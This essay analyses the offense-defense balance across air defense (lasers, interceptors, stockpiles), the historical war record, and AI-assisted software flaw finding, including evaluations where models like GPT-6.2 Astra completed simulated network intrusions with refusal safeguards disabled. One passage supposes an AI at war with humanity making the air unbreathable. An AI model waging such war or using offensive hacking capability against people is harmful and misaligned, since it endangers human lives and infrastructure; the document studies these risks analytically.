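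Lasers therefore scale differently from interceptors. If a group of lasers can destroy 400 drones in the time available, it stops an attack by 400, but nearly every drone beyond that number gets through. If both sides double, the defender is still safe. The outcome depends on the ratio of drones to lasers, and the total size of the two forces matters much less than in the missile formula.

The low price per shot also leaves out the price of the laser. If a laser costs $100 million and destroys 40 drones in a single attack, the defender pays $2.5 million per drone. Over a hundred such attacks, that falls to $25,000. Lasers are therefore a good defense against steady harassment but a poor one against an enemy that saves its drones for one large attack, as a capable planner might.

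Attackers have several other answers:

- A heat-resistant coating that doubles the dwell time halves the number of targets a laser can destroy.
- A spinning rocket spreads the heat around its body, so no single spot stays in the beam.
- Cloud, fog and dust scatter or absorb the light, so an attacker can wait for bad weather.
- A drone that flies low behind hills or buildings is out of sight until it is close.

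Waste heat also limits lasers. If a third of a laser's electricity becomes light, a 100-kilowatt beam leaves 200 kilowatts of heat for the cooling system to remove. Countermeasures against lasers have drawbacks too, since a coating adds weight and a detour uses fuel. Space has no weather, and the limits on range and evasion are different there.

High-power microwave weapons disrupt or burn out electronics. They may work better than lasers against swarms, because their beam is much wider and one pulse can disable many drones. But a wide beam weakens quickly with distance, and metal shielding around the electronics can block much of it. The weapon may also damage the defender's own equipment.

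Israel's experience shows that a laser can work in combat and still add little to a country's defense. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, published in November 2026, reports that Israeli lasers shot down about 40 drones launched by the Lebanese group Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024. The Defense Ministry declared the Iron Beam laser system operational in September 2025. But the military acknowledged in March 2026 that it was not using the system regularly in its war with Iran, and the air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference.

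In *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026), a senior defense official contradicts the ministry's earlier announcement. The official said that as of August 2026 the military had received only one Iron Beam, which was still not operational. Each interception should cost a few shekels, but the system is expensive and covers a radius of only about 10 kilometers. *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that Israel has tested the laser alongside its Iron Dome interceptors as a defense against large swarms.

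The Jerusalem Post cites projections that lasers able to stop long-range ballistic missiles are five to ten years away, or more. Lasers may be able to stop faster drones sooner. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* (2026) cites a media report, attributed to an adviser to Ukraine's president, that a Ukrainian laser had shot down a Russian jet-powered drone for the first time.

### Interception rates in Ukraine

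Ukraine stops most drones but very few ballistic missiles. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the interception rate fell during 2025, then rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March 2026, even as Russia launched a record number of attacks. The share getting through therefore about halved in three months. Ukraine's Defense Ministry credited new air defense systems and improvements to existing ones. In terms of the missile formula, Ukraine raised both D and P faster than Russia raised A.

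Russia also changed its weapons. Its newer Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, have jet engines. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and stopped 91 percent of the other drones, while about 255 jets and 70 others got through. These figures imply that Russia launched about 1,900 drones, including some 1,100 jets, and that Ukraine stopped about 83 percent overall. Jets were less than 60 percent of the drones launched but nearly 80 percent of those that got through.

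Ukraine's record against ballistic missiles is far worse. From September to November 2026 it intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 percent of those launched, according to a Kyiv Post analysis of Air Force data summarized in NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The rate could be this low because interceptors usually miss, or because they work 80 percent of the time but Ukraine had only enough to engage one missile in ten. The total alone isn't enough to determine which. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now*, notes that mobile gun teams and interceptor drones catch most slow drones, while the Defense Ministry is asking allies for better defenses against ballistic missiles.

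### Interception rates in the wars with Iran

Israel has done much better against the same class of weapon. In June 2025 Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days. The Israel Ministry of Defense reported intercepting 86 percent of the missiles and over 99 percent of the drones (*Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*, 2025).

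Such figures are harder to interpret because some missiles fail on their own. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* counts between 59 and 64 missiles that struck Israeli soil, which means that 88 to 90 percent of those launched did not. About half of Iran's missiles had malfunctioned in an earlier attack. If a quarter malfunctioned in 2025, Israel's defenses stopped 84 to 86 percent of the rest, close to the official figure.

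The second war began on February 28, 2026. On March 22 an Israeli military spokesman said that Iran had fired more than 400 ballistic missiles and that Israel had intercepted about 92 percent, as AFP's *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92% intercepted* (2026) reports. By April 8 Iran had fired about 650, according to The New Arab, and the missiles had killed 20 people in Israel and injured about 7,000.

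These rates are compatible with the formula. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* uses fighting in 2024 to estimate that a single Arrow interceptor succeeds 80 to 90 percent of the time. At 80 percent, Israel would stop 86 percent of missiles by firing two interceptors at three of every eight missiles and one at each of the others, and 92 percent by firing two at three of every four. Israel has not published how many interceptors it fired, so this calculation shows only that the formula is plausible.

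Iran also used cluster warheads, which split into many small bombs, to get past the interceptors. The New Arab reports that half of Iran's missiles in 2026 carried them. If a warhead opens high enough, the defender faces dozens of objects instead of one, and systems designed to stop a single warhead cannot intercept them all. The formula leaves out this kind of shared failure. By March 27 the Israeli military had counted 9 hits by ordinary warheads and 30 cases involving cluster warheads.

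### Prices and stockpiles

The offense-defense balance depends on cost, and a high interception rate can be very expensive. The New Arab reports that an Arrow 3 interceptor costs $2 million to $3 million or more, and the Stunner missile used by David's Sling about $1 million. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the American Patriot system, at $3.9 million.

To limit an attack of 100 missiles to one hit, the defender needs 2.4 interceptors per incoming missile. Those interceptors cost about $2.4 million if they are Stunners, $5 million to $7 million if they are Arrow 3s, and over $9 million if they are PAC-3s. If each attacking missile costs less than the interceptors used against it, the balance for this objective favors offense.

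Defending can still be worthwhile at such prices. Israel's Ministry of Defense estimated that its defenses prevented more than $15 billion in property damage in June 2025, or about $27 million for each ballistic missile that Iran launched. A government that compares the price of an interceptor with the damage it prevents will keep buying interceptors. But an attacker who can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors will eventually get through, however valuable the target.

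American forces ran short of interceptors before they ran short of money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated that they fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days of the 2026 war, as Fox News reported. Replacing them at $3.9 million each would cost between $4 billion and $5.6 billion. Fighting resumed after a ceasefire, and by late July CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 interceptors were left, about a third of the prewar stock, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

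By the same estimate, THAAD, an American system that engages missiles at higher altitudes, had 234 to 278 interceptors left, down from 452 before the war. Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) cites a CNN report of much higher use, nearly 80 percent of US THAAD interceptors. Actual stocks are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

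Production was far too slow to keep up. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin could build about 96 THAAD interceptors a year and planned to reach 400. By the CSIS figures, the war used about two years of production at 96 a year, or six months at 400.

Interceptor shortages affect how a defender fights. Park judges in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the air defense campaign was largely successful, but warns that smaller stocks may force American commanders to take more risks. Israel reportedly began to save its Arrow interceptors in late March and rely more on cheaper systems. Turse (2026) writes in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that Iran began to combine attack drones with ballistic missiles as American interceptors ran low.

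### Defending a country against nuclear missiles

An interception rate of 92 percent protects a country fairly well against conventional warheads, but if the warheads are nuclear, the 8 percent that get through could be catastrophic. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California meant to stop a small number of intercontinental missiles from a country such as North Korea. If it fires four at each missile, it can engage 11. The chance that at least one of the 11 gets through is about 2 percent if each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, but 51 percent if each works half the time.

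Decoys make the problem harder. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. One missile that released ten convincing decoys would give the defense 11 targets and could use up all 44 interceptors. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 study by the American Physical Society, concluded that the system's capabilities are low and will probably remain so for the next 15 years, even against an attack by North Korea. Powers with large nuclear arsenals rely instead on the threat of retaliation.

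### When factories run without people

Several features of these wars, most clearly the limited stockpiles, would not carry over to a war between two powers with fully automated production. Iran could strain American defenses partly because factories made so few interceptors, and CSIS researchers attributed a long gap in THAAD deliveries to budgets and production limits. Factories that built more factories would remove much of that constraint for interceptors, but also for the attacker's missiles and drones.

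Current prices are also a poor guide to future prices because they include skilled labor and the cost of making complicated products in small numbers. If machines did all the work, prices would depend mainly on materials, energy and factory time. Some interceptors weigh a few hundred kilograms, while a ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 kilometers weighs many tonnes, so an interceptor could become cheaper than the missile. Automation would probably reduce the price of cheap drones less, since they are already simple to make.

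The recorded rates also reflect unequal opponents. Israel and the United States were bombing Iran's launchers while they shot down its missiles. An analyst quoted by The New Arab says Israel's strikes helped limit the volume and frequency of Iranian attacks. Janes reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war but only about nine a day between the third day and March 17. Against an equal power, a defender could not count on bombing launchers freely. If it could destroy them only by attacking first, the first-strike advantage would grow, even if the cost ratio between missiles and interceptors were favorable.

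These defenses also have not faced attacks on the scale that automated factories could supply. Iran fired its 650 missiles over about 39 days, or about 17 a day, which gave Israel time to reload, move its batteries and adjust its tactics. A power that could build 100,000 missiles would have little reason to fire them that slowly. The outcome would then depend on how many interceptors or lasers the defender had in range on the day of the attack, and on whether its factories survived to build more.

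## The historical record of weapons and war

The wars with Iran lasted months and involved only a few kinds of weapons. A record covering centuries might show whether new technology has ever permanently shifted the offense-defense balance. In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that it rarely has, and that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance should explain why AI is different.

### Six centuries of war deaths

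Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of the share of the world's population killed in war each year since 1400. The rate varies widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* puts the peaks at about 150 deaths per 100,000 people in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second.

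Tabarrok adds two recent examples. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not destroyed a large share of the internet's value. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no visible rise in biological attacks. The genome example is weak because sequencing was still too expensive for any small group during most of that decline. The computing example may partly reflect what people choose to put online, since commerce moved there only after encryption made it safe enough.

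One of Tabarrok's two explanations for this stability is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker has to protect the computers used for hacking, so a technology that makes attack easier also creates problems for whoever uses it.

Both sides also adapt. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometer away, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers.

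This second explanation weakens Tabarrok's conclusion if the balance is defined as a ratio of costs. Suppose an attack becomes ten times cheaper and the defender still stops it by spending ten times as much. Deaths stay the same, but the balance has shifted far toward offense. Stable death rates would then mean that societies have afforded the extra defense so far.

### How much the death figures can show

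The chart's data come from a catalog of conflicts by the political scientist Peter Brecke. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that the catalog is incomplete, especially for earlier centuries and for places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no estimate of deaths, the chart uses 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. It also spreads each conflict's deaths evenly over the years the conflict lasted.

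Even perfect data might not reveal a trend. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether wars between states from 1823 to 2003 fit a model in which wars break out at random at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a fixed power law. Under the power law that best fits the larger wars, a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

A model in which the risk of war stays constant fits the record well. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about once every 6 years before 1940 and once every 13 years afterward. But when Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk of war, 62 percent contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The relative peace would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

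Whether war appears to have declined depends on whether the figures are divided by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw size of wars between 1816 and 2007, but a likely decline relative to world population from 1947 onward. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) found that the number of conflicts per person fell over the period Brecke's catalog covers. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline.

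Clauset's result is a problem for Tabarrok as well as for the view that war is dying out. If chance could explain large wars becoming half as frequent for 60 years, new weapons could also have had a substantial effect that does not show up in the death figures.

### O'Keefe's replies

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe argues that deaths are the wrong measure of the offense-defense balance. The balance concerns a particular pair of rivals, and strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly held far less than 1 percent. The increase may reflect easier conquest, although better transport and administration would also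 let states grow.

O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough to destroy a society. Many societies disappeared because a stronger neighbor conquered or exterminated them before its advantage faded. Tabarrok's chart averages over the whole world, so it can stay level while individual societies vanish.

The third reply concerns Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend. An AI at war with humanity might not need protection from its own weapons. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable, which would force people to live in sealed habitats but might do little harm to machines. This argument applies less well to two superintelligent powers. If both run on machines, each is exposed to whatever it invents, so Tabarrok's explanation holds, but it fails if only one has a population that breathes.

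O'Keefe reads the chart as showing that the worst wars are getting worse. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several have since. A reader of the essay suggested that the peaks may be higher because more countries now fight at the same time, even if each war is no deadlier for the countries in it. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world total, while the world wars involved much of the world at once.

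### Histories that left no historians

A long record of survival is poor evidence that the danger was small, because people can only study histories that somebody survived. Suppose 100 civilizations each face a 50 percent chance of destruction every century. After six centuries, one or two will probably be left, and their historians will find 600 years without a catastrophe.

This selection effect prevents us from observing our own extinction, but not near misses. If past weapons had often come close to ending civilization, the historical record should include wars that killed a third or half of humanity. O'Keefe estimates that the worst conflicts killed barely more than 1 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the weapons used in those wars could not easily have destroyed everyone, but it does not apply to weapons that nobody has used on a large scale.

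Another objection is that human wars are the wrong comparison. About 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct. Invading species or new diseases killed off some of them, and early microbes that released oxygen poisoned much of the life around them. Human conquerors usually want land they can live on, while a competing species has no such restraint. In a comment on O'Keefe's essay, one reader suggested that the fate of the buffalo might be a better guide to conflict with AI than any human war.

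The comparison with species extinction is most useful when one side adapts much faster than the other. A species adapts to a new threat over generations, and many died out from changes in climate that no rival caused. Two superintelligent powers of equal ability could respond to each other at the same speed, so extinction rates are weak evidence of which would win.

### Does technology drive the balance?

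Political scientists have studied whether the offense-defense balance affects when wars occur. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, makes the strongest case that it does, arguing that war is much more likely when conquest is easy or when leaders believe it is. The table gives some of Van Evera's ratings for Europe.

| Period | Military conditions favored | Leaders thought the overall balance favored | War among great powers |
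|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Leaders' beliefs match the amount of war more closely than actual military conditions do, and the two differ most before the First World War.

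Van Evera's second case is ancient China. Before about 550 BCE, defenders often won. Then mass infantry replaced chariots, rulers introduced conscription, and armies grew large enough to march past border forts, leaving only a small force to besiege them. The number of independent states fell from about 200 in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth century and one by the late third. An advantage for attackers can thus end a system of rival states, an effect that a chart of death rates would not show.

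The European ratings are Van Evera's own estimates, and they cover diplomacy as well as weapons. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, complained that an earlier version of the argument depended almost entirely on whether Britain and Bismarck's Germany were acting to restrain aggressors. Fearon instead judged the balance by how wars went, taking short, decisive wars between equal opponents as evidence of strong offense and long wars of attrition as evidence of strong defense.

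By that measure, the usual theory fails. From 1648 to 1789, when fortresses slowed invasions, great powers fought one another about once every seven years, and the median war involving a great power lasted four years. From 1815 to 1913, the median such war lasted less than ten months, which suggests a stronger offense, but great powers fought one another only about once every 25 years. Van Evera, however, rates most of this later period as favoring defenders. Since two specialists can reach opposite judgments about the same century, the historical evidence cannot settle much.

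Fearon's explanation is that a strong offense makes war riskier for whoever starts it, because a ruler who might lose only a few border towns in a slow war could lose the capital in a fast one. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders on record cited a strong offense as a reason for caution.

Fearon also distinguishes the offense-defense balance from one country's lead in using a new weapon. Tanks are said to have favored attackers in the 1930s, yet analysts thought defenders had the advantage in the tank-heavy standoff between NATO and the Warsaw Pact decades later. Germany may have won in 1940 because it understood tanks before its enemies did. In that case, tanks changed the balance of power between particular countries and may have done little to make attack easier than defense.

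Other scholars doubt that technology has much influence on whether states go to war. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology occasionally favors attackers or defenders, but that beliefs about the offense-defense balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Part of the argument, as Blagden summarizes it, is that weapons can't be classified by the traditional rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, because defenders also need mobility to bring up reserves and counterattack, and attackers also need firepower to break through. Lieber also argues that Prussia in the 1860s and Germany in 1914 and 1939 went to war to improve their position against rivals, and used whatever technology they had.

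In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) accepts that there is a balance between offense and defense but argues that it depends mainly on strategy and tactics. According to a 2005 review of Biddle's book *Military Power*, how an army uses its forces matters as much to the outcome as their size or the quality of their weapons.

Blagden takes a middle position. Political rivalry gives states their reasons to attack, and the balance between offense and defense affects whether they act on them. Technology's effect on that decision depends on where the fighting takes place. In 1940 Germany routed the British army in France but could not follow it across the English Channel. The Allies planned to return in 1942, then in 1943, but did so only in 1944, after assembling an overwhelming force. In 1941 mud and swollen rivers helped delay Germany's invasion of the Soviet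 Union from mid-May to late June, although neither side's resources had changed much.

Blagden chose postponed attacks because of another selection effect. The historical record includes only wars that at least one side thought worth starting. It leaves out attacks that strong defenses prevented altogether, so it probably understates how often defense works.

### 1914: a mistake about existing weapons

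The First World War is the standard example of leaders misjudging the balance between offense and defense. The trenches and machine guns that Jervis described favored defenders, and so did railroads. Defenders could bring up reinforcements by rail faster than invaders could, because retreating armies destroyed their tracks and neighboring countries often used different gauges.

European armies nevertheless embraced what Van Evera calls the cult of the offensive. Every major power on the continent planned to attack. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre wanted a larger standing army because reservists took three to four weeks to mobilize, and he expected a war to be over by then.

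This belief affected alliances as well as war plans. Britain and France thought they could not let Russia be defeated, so they felt unable to restrain it. Germany discounted British power because it expected to overrun France before Britain could save it. Governments also kept their plans secret, which led to blunders in the crisis of July 1914.

Scholars dispute how far this was a simple mistake. Blagden notes that some strategists expected a costly and perhaps long war, but thought clever maneuvers could overcome the defenders' advantage. They may have understood the weapons and gambled for political reasons. Fearon adds that scholars drew much of the theory from this war and then tested it on the same war, so it is not surprising that the theory fits.

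In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union made the opposite mistake. They underestimated how well German armor could attack, so they were less anxious to unite against Hitler. In both cases the weapons already existed and governments could study them. Superintelligent planners could run much better simulations, but they would have no record of a war between mature powers to check the results against.

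### From past weapons to mature ones

No past rivals had weapons near the limits of physics, so history cannot show whether those limits favor offense or defense. It can help identify which causes of past victories would still matter. A head start in using a new weapon, as Germany had with tanks, would no longer be an advantage if both sides knew every useful design and the best way to use it, but distance, terrain and the political reasons for war would still matter.

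Defenders would also have fewer ways to adapt. In the past, they could often answer a new weapon with a later invention, though sometimes very slowly. Cannons made castle walls vulnerable in the fifteenth century, and fortresses did not improve enough to more than offset them until the seventeenth. At maturity there would be almost nothing left to invent. A threatened power could still build more defenses or move or spread out its industry. But if the best possible attack cost less than the best possible defense against it, no later discovery would restore the balance.

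## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

Software is the first field in which AI has multiplied the efforts of both attackers and defenders, so it offers an early test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that automated searching for flaws would help attackers first and defenders later. By late 2026, the makers of some widely used software were fixing flaws faster than ever, but many organizations using it were slow to install the fixes.

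### Signs of a turn toward defense

The number of repairs shows whether the defender is winning only if we know how many flaws the software started with. Fixing 1,000 flaws a month for ten months would clear a program that started with 10,000, but would remove only 1% of the flaws from one that started with a million. Nobody knows the starting number for real software. A better sign of progress would be that searches keep getting stronger but find fewer flaws.

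The overlap between two independent searches also gives an estimate of how many flaws a program has. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two teams each find 100 flaws, with 50 in common, the program has about 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 flaws. If they have only 5 in common, it has about 2,000. The estimate is too low if the teams use similar tools, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

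### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Competition organizers can avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves, as the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025). *SoK* (2026), the first systematic analysis of the competition, calls it the largest so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software. DARPA reports that together they found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total number of planted flaws as 70, so the systems found 77 percent and repaired 61 percent. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

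Those results are well short of defensive saturation. The seven teams together left 27 of the 70 planted flaws open. None of their systems found 16 of these, and none repaired the other 11. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. That figure includes searches that found nothing and work duplicated across teams.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the 6 in programs written in C, an older language common in operating systems and industrial devices. Eighteen cases are too few to conclude much about either language, but they show that a system good at finding flaws may not be able to fix them.

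### Discovery speeds up in 2026

AI has improved greatly since that competition. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in the previous month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

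Fixing a thousand flaws in a month might be the start of a turn toward defense. But the early phase would also look like this if the stock of flaws were very large, since so many fixes suggest that many flaws had gone unrepaired.

Better models can also find flaws that older ones miss. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. A defender who had fixed everything the older model could find might still be vulnerable to an attacker using the newer one. As long as search methods keep improving, each new model can give an advantage to whichever side uses it first.

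Defenders can often find flaws before attackers do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The flaw was fixed before release, so it never reached users. AI companies can also give defenders better tools than they give the public. OpenAI gives only security specialists it has approved access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

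Software already in use is harder to protect. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI has found flaws in many internet-connected devices, including some in critical infrastructure.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated network

Finding single flaws is only part of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out an attack across a whole simulated network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one such simulation, an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

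AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The earlier network contained a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new one had stronger security and no deliberate way in. Models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

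GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The task was easier than a real attack for several reasons. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. It adds that AISI had disabled one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked any updates from September 2026 onward. It also describes a configuration error that let the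 models reach internal systems without having to break in first. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder who had already broken into the network would.

The lack of internet access and human guidance also hindered the models. The small network left fewer routes to try, which limited what the test could show. Thesis9 notes that AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

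The test measured only the attacker's side of the offense-defense balance. A company with the same model could pay $168 to attack its own network, close the route the model found, and repeat. If later runs took longer and then began to fail, the network would probably have few routes left. The twelve successes in the test do not show how many separate routes the test network contained, because nobody repaired it between runs.

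The absence of active defenders may be the most important of these conditions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran simulated attacks on two real organizations, and its testers got into both, so the outcome depended on how each organization responded. A water facility quickly detected and blocked the testers, while a government body failed to act on its own security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*).

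### From discovery to an installed repair

Once an attacker and a defender both know about a flaw, the outcome depends on whether the attacker can exploit it before the defender installs a repair. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which skilled researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. They also cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

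Suppose an attacker needs 21 days to exploit a flaw and a company installs the repair in 14, so the company is safe with a week to spare. If both sides become ten times faster, the attacker needs 2.1 days and the company 1.4, so the company is still safe. But if AI cuts the attacker's time to one day and the company still takes 14, it is exposed for 13 days. Organizations that now meet the usual standard may therefore become unsafe without getting any worse at security.

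AI has already shortened parts of the attacker's work. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers with AI can cut the time for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes. AI has shortened the writing of repairs just as much, but installing them takes much longer than writing them. If a repair takes 45 minutes to write and two weeks to install, writing accounts for about 0.2 percent of the total time, so making it instant would barely speed up the process.

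In late November 2026 the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, and they worked against organizations that had neglected basic precautions. Getting better at finding unknown flaws would not have protected those organizations.

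### Why repairs take so long

An organization usually has to test a repair before installing it, because changing one program can break another that depends on it. Installation may require shutting down a service, which is costly for a bank and potentially dangerous for a hospital. Some old devices no longer have a manufacturer to write repairs.

Industrial control systems are especially difficult, since many can't install a repair within three days. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* recommends reducing their exposure to the internet instead. Disconnecting a controller leaves the flaw in place but removes the easiest route to it. It also makes monitoring and maintenance less convenient.

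The NCSC's Dave Chismon sees these difficulties as part of a wider difference between attack and defense. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with a maxim he credits to the computer security researcher Halvar Flake: the attacker's problems are always technical, while the defender's are always political.

In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon gives two main reasons why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. First, an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems do well with that kind of clear feedback, which defensive work often lacks. Second, defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm, but a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for the result.

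This argument is about current AI and organizations. The NCSC is itself planning Cyber Shield, a national system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon accepts that making such agents safe enough to act on their own is an unsolved research problem.

### Organizations that cannot keep up

Many organizations would fall behind even if good automated repair were available. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organizations because they rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. In the British survey, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

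Neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble for small companies. Attackers needed skilled people, who were scarce, so they concentrated on the most profitable targets. If an attack takes $20,000 of skilled labor and a small company is worth $5,000 to the attacker on average, the company is safe without spending anything on security. If AI lowers the attacker's cost to $200, the same company becomes a good target. Much of the damage may also fall on customers whose data leaks, which gives the company less reason to prevent it.

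Companies tend to increase security spending only after being attacked. Murphy and Stone therefore expect a surge of successful attacks before lagging organizations catch up, which could happen even if the leading technology companies had already reached the phase that favors defense. A country gains little from those companies' security if its power grid depends on the organizations that are slowest to improve their own.

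### Two powers that automate repair

A superintelligent power would have no shortage of skilled labor and would not have to wait for committee decisions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is useful for checking which asymmetries between offense and defense would remain. Lohn concludes that hacking is too varied to say in general whether AI favors offense or defense. Published estimates of the cost of offensive operations alone differ by a factor of a million. The table considers eight of the asymmetries Lohn collected, as they would apply to two equal powers with automated repair.

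| Asymmetry | Who benefits now | Between two equal powers with automated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attacker | Mostly disappears |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defender | Disappears, since each power is both |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defender | Matters little without a stronger authority to punish them |
| Defense requires reliability | Attacker | Remains, but spare equipment reduces it |
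| Attackers need only one success | Attacker | Remains wherever one flaw gives access to something vital |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attacker | Remains |
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defender | Remains, and grows if the defender can redesign its systems quickly |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Defender | Remains |

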